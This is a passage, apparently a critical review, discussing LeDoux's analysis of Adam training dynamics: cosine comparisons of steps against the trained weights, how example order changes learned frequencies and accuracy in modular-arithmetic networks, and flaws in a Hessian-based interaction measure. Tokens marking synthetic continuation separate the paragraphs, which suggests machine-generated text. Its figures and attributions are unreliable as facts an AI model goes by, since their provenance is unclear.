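
The first compares descent along the raw gradient with the straight line from the current weights to those of the trained model. The second compares the actual movement during the epoch with the same line. LeDoux notes that the movement can point towards the solution while descent along the raw gradient points away from it, and attributes this to Adam's momentum. For example, if the two weights from earlier must still change by (0.5, −2.0) to reach their trained values, descent along the gradient has a cosine of −0.23 with that line, while the step (+0.1, −1.0) has a cosine of 0.99.

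The comparison favours the step by construction. The actual movements add up to the total weight change, so on the whole they must lead to the final weights. If those weights come from the end of the same run, the last movement has a cosine of exactly one with the direction to them. This would be true even if weight decay had caused all the movement. The measure is better suited to comparing parts of the gradient with each other, as LeDoux recommends.

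A forecast with a fixed preconditioner also cannot account for the order of the training examples, which affected the results of the four runs. Two of the networks reached 99.5% accuracy on new pairs, one after 487 epochs with the examples sorted by remainder and the other after 659 with the repeated random order. The reshuffled run reached 0.30% after 5,000 epochs, and the run sorted by answer stayed at chance. A forecast from the starting weights adds up $Pg_i$ over the examples, and the sum is the same in any order, so each of the three preconditioners would give the same forecast for all four networks.

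The order of the examples affected both what the networks learned and how well they performed. In the circular method described earlier, each circle has a frequency, the number of times the sequence of numbers winds around it. With the examples sorted by remainder, the strongest frequency in the embedding table was 101, close to 9,973 divided by 99, in all six seeds. With the repeated random order in the main run, the strongest frequency was initially 2,205. No individual example contains this information, so a gradient averaged over examples can't be used to forecast which frequency will be strongest.

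Scarce data may exaggerate the effect. With a modulus of 97 and 26.5% of the pairs, the reshuffled network also learned the task, and fixed orders were only about 20% faster in a single seed. Repeating an order also keeps the same examples together in each batch, and LeDoux did not separate the effect of this grouping from the effect of the order. The step and gradient measurements come from one seed per ordering.

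LeDoux attributes the effect of order to the interaction term described at the start, in which one batch's step changes the next batch's gradient through curvature. But the procedure for measuring this term multiplies the second batch's Hessian by the first batch's raw gradient, so it describes the effect of an SGD step. The network instead took Adam's step, which pointed in a very different direction and was many times longer. With the repeated random order, the product had an average length of 123, compared with 3.4 for the gradient LeDoux observed. Subtracting the second batch's gradient before Adam's step from its gradient after the step would measure the interaction directly, without a Hessian.
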